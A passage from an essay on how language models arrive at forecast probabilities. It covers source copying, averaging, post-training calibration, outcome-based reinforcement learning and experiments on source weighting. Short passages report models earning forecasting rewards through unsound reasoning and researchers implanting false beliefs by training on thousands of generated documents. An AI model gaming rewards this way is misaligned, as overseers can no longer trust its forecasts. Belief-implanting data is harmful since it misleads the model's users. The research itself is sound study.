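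Copying is one cause. Cage, Herve and Viaud (2019), in *The Production of Information in an Online World*, found that only 33% of the content in French online news was original, and that a quarter of stories appeared on another site in under four minutes. But removing copies isn't enough, because if a third of the treaty articles are original and they split 23–10, the formula still gives a 99.5% chance of a signing.

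A more serious problem is that people who write independently often rely on the same evidence. Ten reporters may each analyze the same leaked draft, and if the draft is misleading, most of them will be wrong. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove that as such a jury grows, the chance that its majority is right approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. If leaked drafts support the right conclusion 80% of the time, and both conclusions were equally likely beforehand, then even a unanimous verdict from a thousand reporters justifies at most 80% confidence.

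The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why a majority can be unreliable even if the reporters' errors are independent once we account for the evidence they share, such as the draft. Reporters who have a misleading draft are more often wrong than right, so a larger crowd makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The entry adds that all the available evidence together may fail to determine the answer. That must be common with future events. If the governments haven't yet decided, no amount of text can reveal their decision.

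Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Even if the errors of equally precise numerical estimates have a correlation of only 0.1 with each other, the average of any number of them is no more precise than the average of ten independent estimates. Assuming that a hundred articles have ten effective origins is therefore not especially pessimistic.

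### What averaging does to probabilities

Some sources do give probabilities, and the most common way to combine these is a simple or weighted average, which statisticians call a *linear pool*. Frequency matching is a linear pool that counts each article that says "will" as a forecast of 100% and each that says "won't" as 0%. Zhang and colleagues' formula for the imitating model has the same form.

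Ranjan and Gneiting prove in *Combining probability forecasts* (2010) that averaging calibrated forecasts that differ always produces an uncalibrated one. The average is underconfident. Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera had established a related result in 1995, and Hora another in 2004, according to *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011).

For example, two forecasters each see a different clue about an event that has a 50% chance of happening. Each clue points the right way 80% of the time, independently of the other, so each forecaster says either 80% or 20%, and both are calibrated. When both say 80%, the average is also 80%. But each clue multiplies the odds by four, so the odds are 16 to one and the event happens 94% of the time. The average is too low because the second forecast is new evidence, and averaging treats it as a repetition of the first. When the two disagree, their average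 of 50% is correct.

Averaging still improves the expected Brier score, from 0.160 for each forecaster alone to 0.131, although combining the clues correctly would bring it down to 0.118. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) measures the average's underconfidence by how much better it scores than its own probabilities imply. The paper finds that for calibrated forecasters this gap is twice their expected disagreement, where disagreement is their mean squared distance from the average. In the example, the average forecast implies a score of 0.189, so the gap is 0.058, twice the expected disagreement of 0.029.

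Confident articles are not calibrated forecasts, however, and averaging can work better when the sources exaggerate. Suppose the two forecasters see the same clues as before but say 95% or 5% where 80% or 20% would be right. When both say 95%, the average is 95% and the event happens 94% of the time. Their overconfidence almost exactly cancels the underconfidence that averaging creates, but this is luck and depends on the clues being independent. If both forecasters saw a single clue, they would always agree, and when they said 95%, the event would happen only 80% of the time.

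The same cancellation can make the share of text on each side a good forecast. With even prior odds and five independent origins, each right 60% of the time, a 3–2 split justifies a probability of 0.60 and a 4–1 split justifies 0.77, close to the 60% and 80% that frequency matching gives. Frequency matching is too low when ten such origins split 7–3, and too high when all five agree, which justifies only 0.88. A model could therefore be fairly well calibrated on some set of questions without doing any pooling beyond counting.

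Statisticians can correct a linear pool, for instance with a curve that pushes its forecasts away from 50%. But *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, notes that the right correction depends on whether the individual forecasts in the pool are overconfident or underconfident. Fitting the correction requires past forecasts with known outcomes, as does choosing a temperature.

### Predictions of the view, and polarized camps

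If models pool their sources, their probabilities should depend on more than the balance of the text. Seventy independent reports against thirty should shift a model's probability further than seven against three, although the share is the same. Forty reprints of one wire story should barely shift it. The probability should also be lower when the kind of event being predicted is rare, and a rumour from an outlet that is always announcing breakthroughs should count for little. Frequency matching predicts none of these adjustments. A good score on past questions is weaker evidence of pooling than these adjustments would be, because a model that only matched the balance of the text could also score well by accident.

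Pooling should work best where many people look at different evidence and have little reason to follow each other, and worst where opinion is divided into camps whose members copy each other. Suppose seventy articles predict a signing and all repeat the government's line, while thirty deny it and all repeat the opposition's. The hundred articles then have at most two independent sources. If those are equally reliable, they cancel out, and the right answer is the prior probability. If the government's supporters write another hundred articles, their share of the text rises from 70% to 85%, but there is no new evidence. Lowering the temperature makes this worse, because the model then gives the larger camp's answer every time.

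A camp's line may not even count as one vote. If the government would promise a signing whether or not it expected one, its promise leaves the odds unchanged. Abreu and colleagues concede that voting fails when sources share misconceptions. They offer selection as the alternative, but that requires the better-informed camp to write more. Krestnikov similarly expects that training would fail to filter out a false system whose errors are consistent with each other, and a political camp's account of the talks is often consistent in this way.

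Polarized text can contain useful evidence, mostly in articles that contradict their own side's usual position. Suppose an opposition columnist would predict a signing 30% of the time if one were coming and 5% of the time if it weren't. One such column multiplies the odds by six, more than the margin of four does in the 7–3 example, but in a count of articles it would add only one to the seventy.

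## The view that later training and reasoning set the number

The first two views both trace a model's probability back to pretraining. But people put their questions to an assistant rather than a base model, and the assistant has gone through post-training and often writes several paragraphs of reasoning before it states a number. The third view holds that these later steps largely determine the number, and that the balance of the training text matters much less.

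### Why base models are calibrated and assistants often aren't

Some of the best evidence that post-training changes a model's probabilities comes from Nakkiran and colleagues, who measure confidence by sampling many answers and taking the share that agree in meaning. They first explain why this share should match accuracy in a base model. If a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on some set of two-answer questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time, lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce its average loss from 0.696 to 0.673. This change is simple enough that pretraining should make it.

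A model writes one word at a time, so to lower the total probability of every answer that means "Paris", it has to adjust the probabilities for its first word, before it has settled on a phrasing. It can do this only if it already has some internal estimate of how likely it is to give a Paris-type answer. The theory therefore predicts calibration when a base model answers directly. It doesn't predict calibration when the model first works through a problem, because the final answer then depends on reasoning it hasn't written yet. The theory also doesn't cover post-training that rewards good answers instead of minimising cross-entropy.

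Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters, including the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. They used two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions, and sampled 50 answers to each question. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with under a billion parameters. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, and most of these were overconfident.

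A comparison of three versions of one Mistral model suggests that *preference training*, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers, worsens calibration. The base version and a version trained further on example answers were both fairly well calibrated. Training on example answers uses the same loss as pretraining. A third version, which had also gone through preference training, was much worse calibrated.

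An older explanation is that models sound too certain because of the people who judge their answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined the comparisons that developers used for preference training and found that human raters were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. The nine language models in the study, accessed in 2023, were wrong in 47% of the answers they gave with expressions of certainty. The Mistral comparison, a newer test of preference training, is consistent with this explanation. However, it measured agreement among sampled answers, so it can't show whether a dislike of hedging was the cause.

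These experiments don't show that base models are calibrated about unsettled events. Every question had a known answer, and most text on such questions presumably agrees with the answer key. The theory depends on that agreement, and Nakkiran and colleagues accept that it could fail on questions about common misconceptions, where people often write the wrong answer. The same problem arises with unsettled events, because the share of text predicting an event may not match its probability. The experiments also didn't test stated probabilities, so they can't show how post-training affects a written "70%".

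### What reasoning does to a forecast

When base models reasoned step by step before answering maths problems, they lost their calibration and, unexpectedly, became underconfident. The answer they gave most often was almost always right, but enough of the 50 attempts produced other answers to keep the most common answer's share well below 100%.

In forecasting, reasoning can have the opposite effect. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) had models write a rationale and then answer "Yes" or "No", and used the token probability of "Yes" as the forecast. The rationale, in effect a one-sided source written by the model itself, had often pushed that probability close to 0 or 1 before the model answered. For Llama 3.3 70B, the resulting Brier score was 0.265, which is worse than always answering 50%. When the same model stated its forecasts as percentages,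 the score was 0.157. The AUC was 0.66 with either method, so both sets of forecasts ranked the events equally well and differed only in how extreme they were.

Reasoning also changes the percentages a model states, and sometimes makes them less accurate. *CHAIN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared direct and step-by-step forecasts from GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, on four sets of questions. Reasoning improved the average Brier score from 0.269 to 0.246, but nearly all of the gain came from two of the sets. On questions from Polymarket, where people bet on events, the score worsened from 0.232 to 0.249.

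### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Post-training can also target the stated probability directly. Developers take questions whose outcomes are now known, have the model forecast them from earlier information, and reward it according to the outcome. If an event has probability $p$ and the model states $f$, its expected Brier score is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when $f = p$. If the treaty articles split 70–30 but the governments sign only 40% of treaties like this one, a model that repeats the 70% has an expected score of 0.33. A model that says 40% has an expected score of 0.24. Rewarding low Brier scores therefore pushes the model away from the balance of the text wherever that balance is misleading, which pretraining on the same articles would never do. Rewarding the model for being on the right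 side of 50% wouldn't be enough, since forecasts of 40% and 1% would get the same reward.

The usual method is a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model reasons through the same question several times, ending each time with a probability. When the outcome is known, the algorithm compares each forecast's reward with the group's average and makes the better forecasts more likely. A single outcome can easily favour the wrong forecast. Suppose the governments have a 40% chance of signing, and the model forecasts 40% once and 0% once. The 0% forecast scores higher by 0.16 if they don't sign, and the 40% forecast scores higher by 0.64 if they do. Over many such questions, the 40% forecast scores higher by an average of 0.16.

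Standard GRPO prevents this because it also divides each reward by the spread of rewards in the group. With two forecasts, the higher-scoring one then gets the same credit however large its lead. The 0% forecast scores higher six times out of ten, so training now favours it. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found that models trained with standard GRPO to predict chance outcomes were highly overconfident, while two algorithms without the division produced well-calibrated models.

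In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Polymarket. With standard GRPO, 39% of its forecasts fell within ten points of 0% or 100%, compared with 8% without GRPO's division step. This strongly supports the third view, because both versions started from the same pretrained model, and a small change to a formula used in later training changed how often the forecasts were near certain.

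### What outcome training has gained

Turtel and colleagues gave their model news headlines from before each forecast date and tested it on 1,265 later questions. Using another algorithm that avoids the division, and combining seven forecasts for each question, improved the Brier score from 0.215 to 0.190. OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202, and Polymarket's prices scored 0.151.

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions made from news articles, using the log score as the reward. On 293 questions from Metaculus, the Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179 and the calibration error from 0.22 to 0.10. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model lowered its Brier score only to 0.239, so the gain didn't come from repeated sampling. But the untrained model was barely better than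 always forecasting 50%, which left a lot of room for improvement.

Questions with many possible answers need a different reward. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, generated about 52,000 questions from news, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, and asked for an answer with a probability. A reward for correct answers alone led to such poor calibration that the model would have scored better by stating zero confidence every time. A Brier-type reward alone fixed that, but the model then answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, because an honest guess with a 10% chance of being right scores only 0.01 on average. Adding a point for each correct answer raised that average to 0.11 and cut "Unknown" to about 4% of answers. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so it creates no reason to exaggerate. The resulting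 8-billion-parameter model was competitive with much larger ones, and its calibration also improved on general knowledge and science questions.

Outcomes are a noisy training signal, however. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, an Oxford thesis, reports that models trained on outcomes ended up answering 50% to everything. Levy had more success training on market prices. After training on prices from 512 Polymarket questions, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters matched the market more closely than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. This result shows that a small model can learn to imitate a crowd's probabilities, but leaves open whether it can predict events. In a note from October 2026, Levy adds that the outcome experiments used the GRPO division described above, which weakens the case against training on outcomes.

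Xu et al. (2026) raise a related worry in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that rewarding a model for one realised outcome can encourage reasoning that merely rationalises that outcome. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that a model can easily earn forecasting rewards without sound reasoning. Training reinforces a bad argument for "yes" whenever the answer happens to be yes.

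Newer systems are also trained to search for evidence. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a model that searches for information on real questions and learns from their outcomes each day, and its forecasts improved over eight days of training. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports that a trained Qwen model finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256. That difference is too small to separate them on 265 questions, and a constant forecast of 50% would have scored better, at 0.25. The result is impressive mainly because the trained model cost about 5% as much as the larger models.

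### Correcting the number afterwards

If outcome training mostly fixes how extreme a model's forecasts are, a correction that needs much less compute should do nearly as well. Dai and colleagues' *Beta-Bernoulli calibrator* provides a way to check this. It is a separate model with a billion parameters that takes a question and another model's forecast and returns a probability distribution over the event's chance. The mean of this distribution is the corrected forecast, and its spread measures the calibrator's uncertainty.

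The calibrator can't learn that spread from outcomes alone, because a firm 60% and a tentative 60% receive the same score whether or not the event happens. So Dai and colleagues also trained it to match the spread of human forecasts, using individual forecasts on Metaculus and price movements over time on Polymarket. On 1,614 questions that resolved after the training period, the calibrator improved the Brier score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.146 to 0.125 and cut its calibration error from 0.10 to 0.03.

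They ran the same test on Qwen3-32B and on the version that *Future-as-Label* trained on outcomes. They also tried a simple curve, fitted to past outcomes, that replaces each stated probability with a corrected one. The last two columns show results on Kalshi, a prediction market whose data was not used to train the calibrator or fit the curve.

| Forecasts from Qwen3-32B | Brier, Metaculus and Polymarket | AUC | Brier, Kalshi | AUC |
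|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.158 | 0.661 | 0.238 | 0.651 |
| Corrected with a fitted curve | 0.137 | 0.662 | 0.244 | 0.651 |
| After outcome training | 0.137 | 0.677 | 0.258 | 0.638 |
| After the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.133 | 0.686 | 0.228 | 0.658 |

On Metaculus and Polymarket, applying the curve gave the same Brier score as outcome training. The curve can't reorder the forecasts, so it improves only their calibration. Outcome training improved the ordering, but only slightly. On Kalshi, both methods made the forecasts worse than the original model's, which suggests that much of what they had learned was specific to their training questions.

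The calibrator held up better on Kalshi, but it still relies on Claude's original forecast. When Dai and colleagues gave it only the question, its AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.65. Much of the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones therefore came from Claude, the larger model, and the calibrator mainly rescaled its probabilities.

### Asking for better reasoning

If reasoning at answer time sets the number, instructions about how to reason should affect its accuracy. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 38 prompts. One was a plain request for a percentage, and the others added instructions such as to reason step by step, to start from how often similar events happen, or to imagine that the forecast had failed. Four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 100 questions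 that resolved after their training cutoffs.

In the main analysis, no prompt reliably beat the plain request. The largest estimated improvement in Brier score was 0.014, which was not significant after correction for the number of prompts. Two prompts made forecasts reliably worse, by about 0.03 each. One was an instruction to use Bayesian reasoning, and the other was an instruction to propose several answers and choose among them. In a simpler analysis, also planned in advance, three prompts showed small gains, and two of those were about the frequency of similar events.

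Longer prompts did no better. A second study combined the more promising instructions, added prompts from other research and from automatic prompt generators, and included the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. Again, no prompt reliably improved results in the main analysis, and one written by expert human forecasters made them worse.

The Bayesian prompt did move the forecasts further from 50%, from an average distance of 13 points with the plain request to 20 points. So instructions can make forecasts more extreme without making them better informed. With only 100 questions, the study could have missed a gain of around 0.01, but probably not a large one.

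These results are evidence against the idea that better prompts can produce much better probabilities. They are weaker evidence about trained reasoning, because a model rewarded thousands of times for accurate forecasts may reason differently from one whose instructions just mention the word "Bayesian". The models also received no news with the questions, so even a model that reasoned better would have had little new evidence to use.

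### How much of the text's slant survives

Ordinary post-training leaves some slant in place. The assistants that overestimated Kamala Harris's favourability in 2024 had all gone through it, and most of the persistent biases in the Olmo model were already there after pretraining.

Outcome training should remove more, but it can correct only the errors that show up on its training questions. Suppose a model assigns 70% to every forecast in two sets of equal size, one about treaties and one about court rulings. If 40% of the treaties are signed and 80% of the rulings go the predicted way, 60% of the predicted events happen overall. Changing every forecast to 60% would make the model perfectly calibrated across both sets but leave it off by 20 points on each topic. To learn to lower its treaty forecasts and raise its court forecasts, the model needs enough resolved questions about each topic,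 and few topics have many. The failures on Kalshi fit this account. Liu and colleagues likewise describe forecasting errors as varying between subject areas.

The training questions can also be slanted. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that questions drawn only from news give a skewed sample of events. If an article reports that a merger went through, software can turn it into a question about whether the merger would happen. Mergers that fall through unreported never become questions, so completed mergers look too common in the training set, even though each question is scored correctly. Training on market prices avoids this problem, but the model then learns the traders' mistakes.

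Training a model to give better probabilities does not protect it from a bad source in its prompt. In Levy's example, a trained model was asked whether Israel or Iran would break their 2025 ceasefire by 11 July. A summary written by another model wrongly stated that this had already happened. The trained model answered 100%, while the market price implied a chance of 0.6%.

All these studies compared forecasts with outcomes or prices, but none measured how balanced the models' training text was. To find out how much slant survives outcome training, researchers would have to pretrain two copies of a model on text with opposite slants, give both the same outcome training, and see whether their forecasts converge.

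## Does training weigh sources or only count them?

If 70 of a hundred articles about a treaty take one side and 30 take the other, a model trained on them might give the two sides probabilities of 70% and 30%. It might also form a better estimate, if some articles are more believable than others and it learns which. Real news is poorly suited to testing this, because nobody knows how many independent sources lie behind a model's training text or which of them were right. Researchers have therefore built artificial text in which they control both.

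### Measuring a preference for correct answers

Krestnikov trained models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems with worked solutions in English. Every problem occurred twice, once solved correctly and once with an error, so counting alone would not favour either solution. In one version of the text, the errors were random slips, such as simplifying $6x + 15 - 4x$ to $2x + 11$. In another, the false solutions to each type of problem all contained the same kind of error, such as expanding $a(b+c)$ as $ab + c$.

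Researchers usually test such models on pairs of solutions, counting how often the model assigns a higher probability to the correct one than to a wrong one. This test is misleading when errors are random. A solution could go wrong in twelve ways on average, so a frequency-matching model assigns each error only about 4% and ranks the correct solution higher every time.

Krestnikov's remedy is to compare the correct solution with all the possible errors together:

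$$S = \frac{c}{c + e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_N}$$

Here $S$ is the correct solution's summed share, $c$ is its probability, and $e_1$ to $e_N$ are the probabilities of the $N$ possible errors.

Pure frequency matching scores exactly 50% on this measure, however many forms the errors take. The treaty articles needed the same correction when the doubters disagreed about why the talks would fail.

The correction removes most of the apparent preference. With random errors, the largest main model (86 million parameters) favoured the correct solution in 87.4% of pairs, but the correct solution's summed share was only 59.0%.

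| Parameters | Random errors, pairs won | Random errors, summed share | One consistent error, summed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

Small models put some probability on solutions that never occurred in training, so their very low shares don't mean that they preferred errors. When Krestnikov trained models on related problems with no errors, the smallest put only 64.1% on the correct solution, compared with 99.7% for the largest. On a second set of texts, built differently, the preference for correct solutions appeared at 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

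### Scattered errors and consistent errors

The models gave one consistent false rule about as much probability as the correct one. The correct solution's share was between 43.5% and 48.8%. The false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability, which helps explain the small shortfall below 50%. Among solutions of equal length, the share was 46.7–49.3%.

Krestnikov found the same in ordinary prose. Half the text in this test was Wikipedia paragraphs with names swapped consistently, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". The models favoured the original paragraph in only 46–49% of pairs.

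Random errors lost nine points when consistent ones lost none, probably because correct solutions are easier to learn than random errors. One set of rules produces all the correct solutions, whereas a model has to memorise each random error separately. The training loss doesn't reward the extra nine points, because half the solutions in the text are wrong and a model that fitted the text perfectly would score 50%.

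The contrast is sharper when false text is in the majority. With four random errors for every correct solution, frequency matching would give the correct one 20%, but the 86-million-parameter models gave it 36%, or 31% among solutions of equal length. Models adopted a consistent false rule much more readily, preferring it in 72% of pairs when it made up 60% of the text and in 90% of pairs when it made up 80%.

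The pairwise test is fair here, because the false rule gives only one wrong answer to each problem. But the 72% and 90% come only from the smallest models, and they aren't probabilities. A model that matched frequencies perfectly would give the false rule's answer the higher probability in every pair once that rule accounted for more than half the text. So these figures show which answer gets more probability, but not how much it gets.

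Scattered errors matter most when a model has to give a single answer. Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models write solutions to 500 test problems, always choosing the most probable next token. Models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of them, compared with 35.5% for those trained with a consistent error. As with the chess models at low temperature, the correct answer can be chosen without gaining any probability, because the wrong answers split the rest.

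### Errors that a model can predict

Unlike a consistent error, a random error produces a wrong answer that the model can't predict. To test whether this matters, Krestnikov made each false answer wrong by an amount taken from a fixed table of ten entries. In the easiest version, one digit of the problem determined the entry, so if a certain number ended in 7, the false answer might always be 12 too high. In harder versions, the entry depended on the sum of two or three digits, and the models learned these rules less well.

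These models were larger, at 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and the test problems were new to them. In every row below except the last, Krestnikov scored the correct answer against the same family of possible wrong answers, about 17 or 18 per problem.

| How the text chose its wrong answer | Correct answer's share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By a calculation that no model managed to learn | 53.2–56.1% |
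| By the sum of three digits | 47.6–48.8% |
| By the sum of two digits | 48.6–49.2% |
| By one digit | 43.1–44.7% |
| By one consistent rule | 49.3–50.7% |

The correct answer had an advantage only when the models couldn't predict the error. The ranges cover all the model sizes tested, and the pattern shows no sign of fading in larger models.

When only the correct answer and the wrong answer used in the text are compared, the correct answer still had a share of about 65% in the 474-million-parameter models, so the share of 43% doesn't show a preference for the false answer. The rest of the false share was spread over other wrong answers, perhaps because these models' arithmetic was less certain. Krestnikov's saved results aren't enough to tell whether that is the reason.

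In the treaty example, reporters who make mistakes for unrelated reasons are like the random errors. A party newspaper that always follows its leader's line is more like the one-digit rule, because anyone who knows the leader's position can predict what the newspaper will print. These experiments suggest that training would do little to discount the newspaper, at least if nothing else in the text shows that the line is wrong.

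### Withdrawn claims and an exception

An earlier version of Krestnikov's paper made the bolder argument that models favour whichever system is easier to compress, so a false system should lose more probability the more complicated it is. The main evidence was that the pairwise test result rose from 47% with one false rule to 79% when the text used one of two at random. But the summed share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, because the rise in the pairwise result came entirely from dividing the false probability between two answers.

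A second test varied the number of constants in a false rule from 1 to 64. Across this range, the correct answer's share in the largest models rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when measured against the one wrong answer in the text, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when measured against all the possible wrong answers. Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim about complexity, as well as the claims that consistent errors fall below chance and that models of every size prefer correct answers. The paper's title still mentions compression, but only as a motivation.

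The simplest rule in the same test was an exception to the main finding. It added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a solution and left the remaining steps correct. Although this error was consistent, the correct answer still had the larger share, at 55.6% in the largest models and 62.6% in the smallest. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for why consistency didn't protect this false rule.

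Models may also favor consistent errors less when other text provides a way to check them. When Krestnikov added verification steps that depended on other kinds of problem, models preferred the correct solution in 60–71% of pairs, up from 47–51%. This would fit the idea that models learn to discount claims that conflict with the rest of their text. But Krestnikov used only the pairwise test here, so the true effect may be smaller.

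### From mathematics to forecasts

Even the largest of these models are far smaller than commercial ones, and they trained on less than half of their text. The architecture may matter too, since a 413-million-parameter model of an older design showed almost no preference against random errors, with a share of 51.2%. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

A more basic problem is that mathematical errors are an imperfect substitute for rival predictions. The correct answer to an equation follows from a rule that a model can learn from other problems. It has no such rule for working out whether two governments will sign a treaty. Neither "will" nor "won't" is easy to derive from the rest of the text, so correct forecasts may not have the advantage that correct solutions had over random errors.

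Forecasters' errors are also rarely independent, because forecasters share evidence and a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Someone who wrongly expected the talks to fail may still have reasoned well. If the chance of a signing was 40% and the governments signed, the doubters made a reasonable forecast that turned out wrong.

I expect the result about consistent errors to carry over more easily than the result about random ones, but the mathematical experiments can't confirm this.

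### Learning which source to believe

Krestnikov's solutions carried no names, so their content was the only information the models had about them. News articles usually have a masthead or a byline, and a model may learn to use it because it can help predict the next word.

Suppose two newspapers contradict each other about every treaty, and later reports agree with the first newspaper 90% of the time. A model that ignores the names and gives each version 50% has an average loss of 0.69 when it predicts the outcome in a later report. Giving the first newspaper's version 90% lowers the loss to 0.33. If later reports agree with the first newspaper 75% of the time, the lowest achievable loss is 0.56. At 50%, the names don't help the model predict the outcome, and the lowest achievable loss is 0.69 again.

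Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested something very close to this with GPT-3 in *Taken out of context*. They invented 60 chatbots and two news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting descriptions of what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions with no source attached, and these agreed with one of the two sources. The other 20 had only the conflicting descriptions. After training, the researchers asked the model what those 20 chatbots did.

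| How often the unattributed text agreed with TechNews | How often the model gave TechNews's answer |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

Counting can't explain the first three rows, because both sources had described the 20 test chatbots. The model must have learned something about the sources from the other 40. But it seems to have picked the better source instead of weighting each by its reliability. A source that is right 75% of the time justifies 75% confidence, but the model followed it 92% of the time. Picking the better source is the best policy when giving a single answer, but 92% would be overconfident as a probability.

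Berglund and colleagues required the model only to recall a description. When they asked models to act on the more reliable description, their early results were inconclusive.

A similar experiment, first released in the same year, shows that a source's record can change how a model learns *later* text. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave famous people random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Each definition began with one of two tags, which were random strings. The first tag appeared only on correct definitions, and the second only on wrong ones. Separate questions and answers showed whether a definition was correct. For instance, an answer saying that xyz was a queen supported the Cleopatra definition.

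The researchers then trained the model on definitions of *new* aliases, with no questions or answers to check them against. The model answered questions about these aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent across 20 repetitions. It disappeared when each tag was right only half the time, as expected from the loss calculation.

When one tag was right 95% of the time and the other was wrong 95% of the time, the model absorbed the reliable tag's false definitions more than the unreliable tag's true ones, even though the questions and answers contradicted the false ones. A source's record of reliability could thus outweigh direct evidence about a particular claim.

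In a test that asked directly whom an alias referred to, though, the model did better on new definitions with a third, unfamiliar tag than on those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain this, and it didn't happen when they combined the two stages of training. This result may mean that the model had mainly learned to discount the unreliable source rather than to favour the reliable one.

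The researchers also can't fully explain the effect. They suggest that training might make the updates from reliable definitions align more closely with the updates from the matching answers, or that the model learns to retrieve information from reliable definitions more often. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets both these findings and Berglund's as inference about how reliable a source is. That interpretation fits the behaviour, but the experiments don't show that the model explicitly makes such an inference.

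### Agreement with the majority

The way an article is written can also affect how much probability a model gives its claims. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, wrote conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people and trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on equal numbers of each version. When one version was in newspaper style and the other in the style of a novel, the model gave more probability to the newspaper's facts 63.9% of the time. It favoured newspaper style over social media style 60.7% of the time, and good spelling over bad 59.5% of the time. Each fact had only one competing version, so these preferences can't be explained by errors being split among several versions.

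When Li and colleagues wrote the test statements in the style of a novel, the model still favoured the newspaper's facts 64.8% of the time, so its preference didn't simply reflect the style of the test. The preference in this test varied between facts. It was 83.5% for the subject a person had studied but only 56.5% for the person's employer.

Li and colleagues suggest that models learn to favour styles whose claims agree with most other text. To test this, they attached invented newspaper names to the biographies and added neutral biographies that supported one group of newspapers or the other. With equal support, the model had almost no preference. As the support became more lopsided, the model increasingly favoured the better-supported group, including for people with no neutral biographies. In the same way, balanced support removed the preference for newspaper style, and nine-to-one support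 for the novels reversed it.

A source gains weight in training by agreeing with other text, whether or not that text is true. If a large political camp fills the training text with its own account of past events, its newspapers will agree with the majority and look reliable. Weighing sources this way could then strengthen the dominant framing instead of correcting it. Weighing sources helps only if the text that settles past disputes comes from outside the camp.

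Models may also weigh an article by the other claims in it. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained small models on pairs of statements that were either both correct or both random. If the first statement is wrong, the second probably is too, so a model can reduce its loss by recognising which kind of text it is reading. The reduction is largest, at 0.69, when half of the pairs are correct. The models first memorised the facts and later learned to separate true contexts from false ones.

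"True" here only means the most frequent answer for a subject. The false answers were random, so no single one could be as frequent as the correct answer. Ravfogel and colleagues didn't test consistent false accounts, which Krestnikov's models failed to filter out.

### Newer tests on larger models

The newest direct test of source credibility found little effect. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that all supported one false claim, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F. They then rewrote the documents so that the people and institutions in them were well known, invented or missing. These changes had no clear effect on how far the model adopted the claim.

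Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests. This may be loosely related to the preference for formal text, although the rewriting also made the documents more generic. Whether the documents were consistent with each other and stated the claim directly mattered much more.

These results are evidence against the idea that a respected name automatically gives a claim more weight in training. They are weaker evidence about conflicts between sources, because all the new documents about the claim agreed. A respected name also had little room to help, because the credibility test used the full 40,000 documents, and Slocum and colleagues found that about 10,000 were usually enough to implant the more plausible false claims.

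Other researchers have added source labels to ordinary pretraining text. According to *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model that saw each document's web address learned as much from 60 billion tokens as a standard model did from 100 billion. Labels for document quality didn't help in that study, but *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that finer-grained quality labels do.

It is tempting to conclude that the models learned which websites to trust. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) raises this possibility, but also suggests that labels may merely help a model organise its text, without any knowledge of which groups are good. Labels for a document's topic worked about as well as its source, which seems to me to favour the duller explanation. (Models also treat labelled sources differently when conflicting documents appear in a prompt, as *Whose Facts Win?*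 (2026) reports, but that doesn't require any learning during training.)

### Claims whose outcome is still unknown

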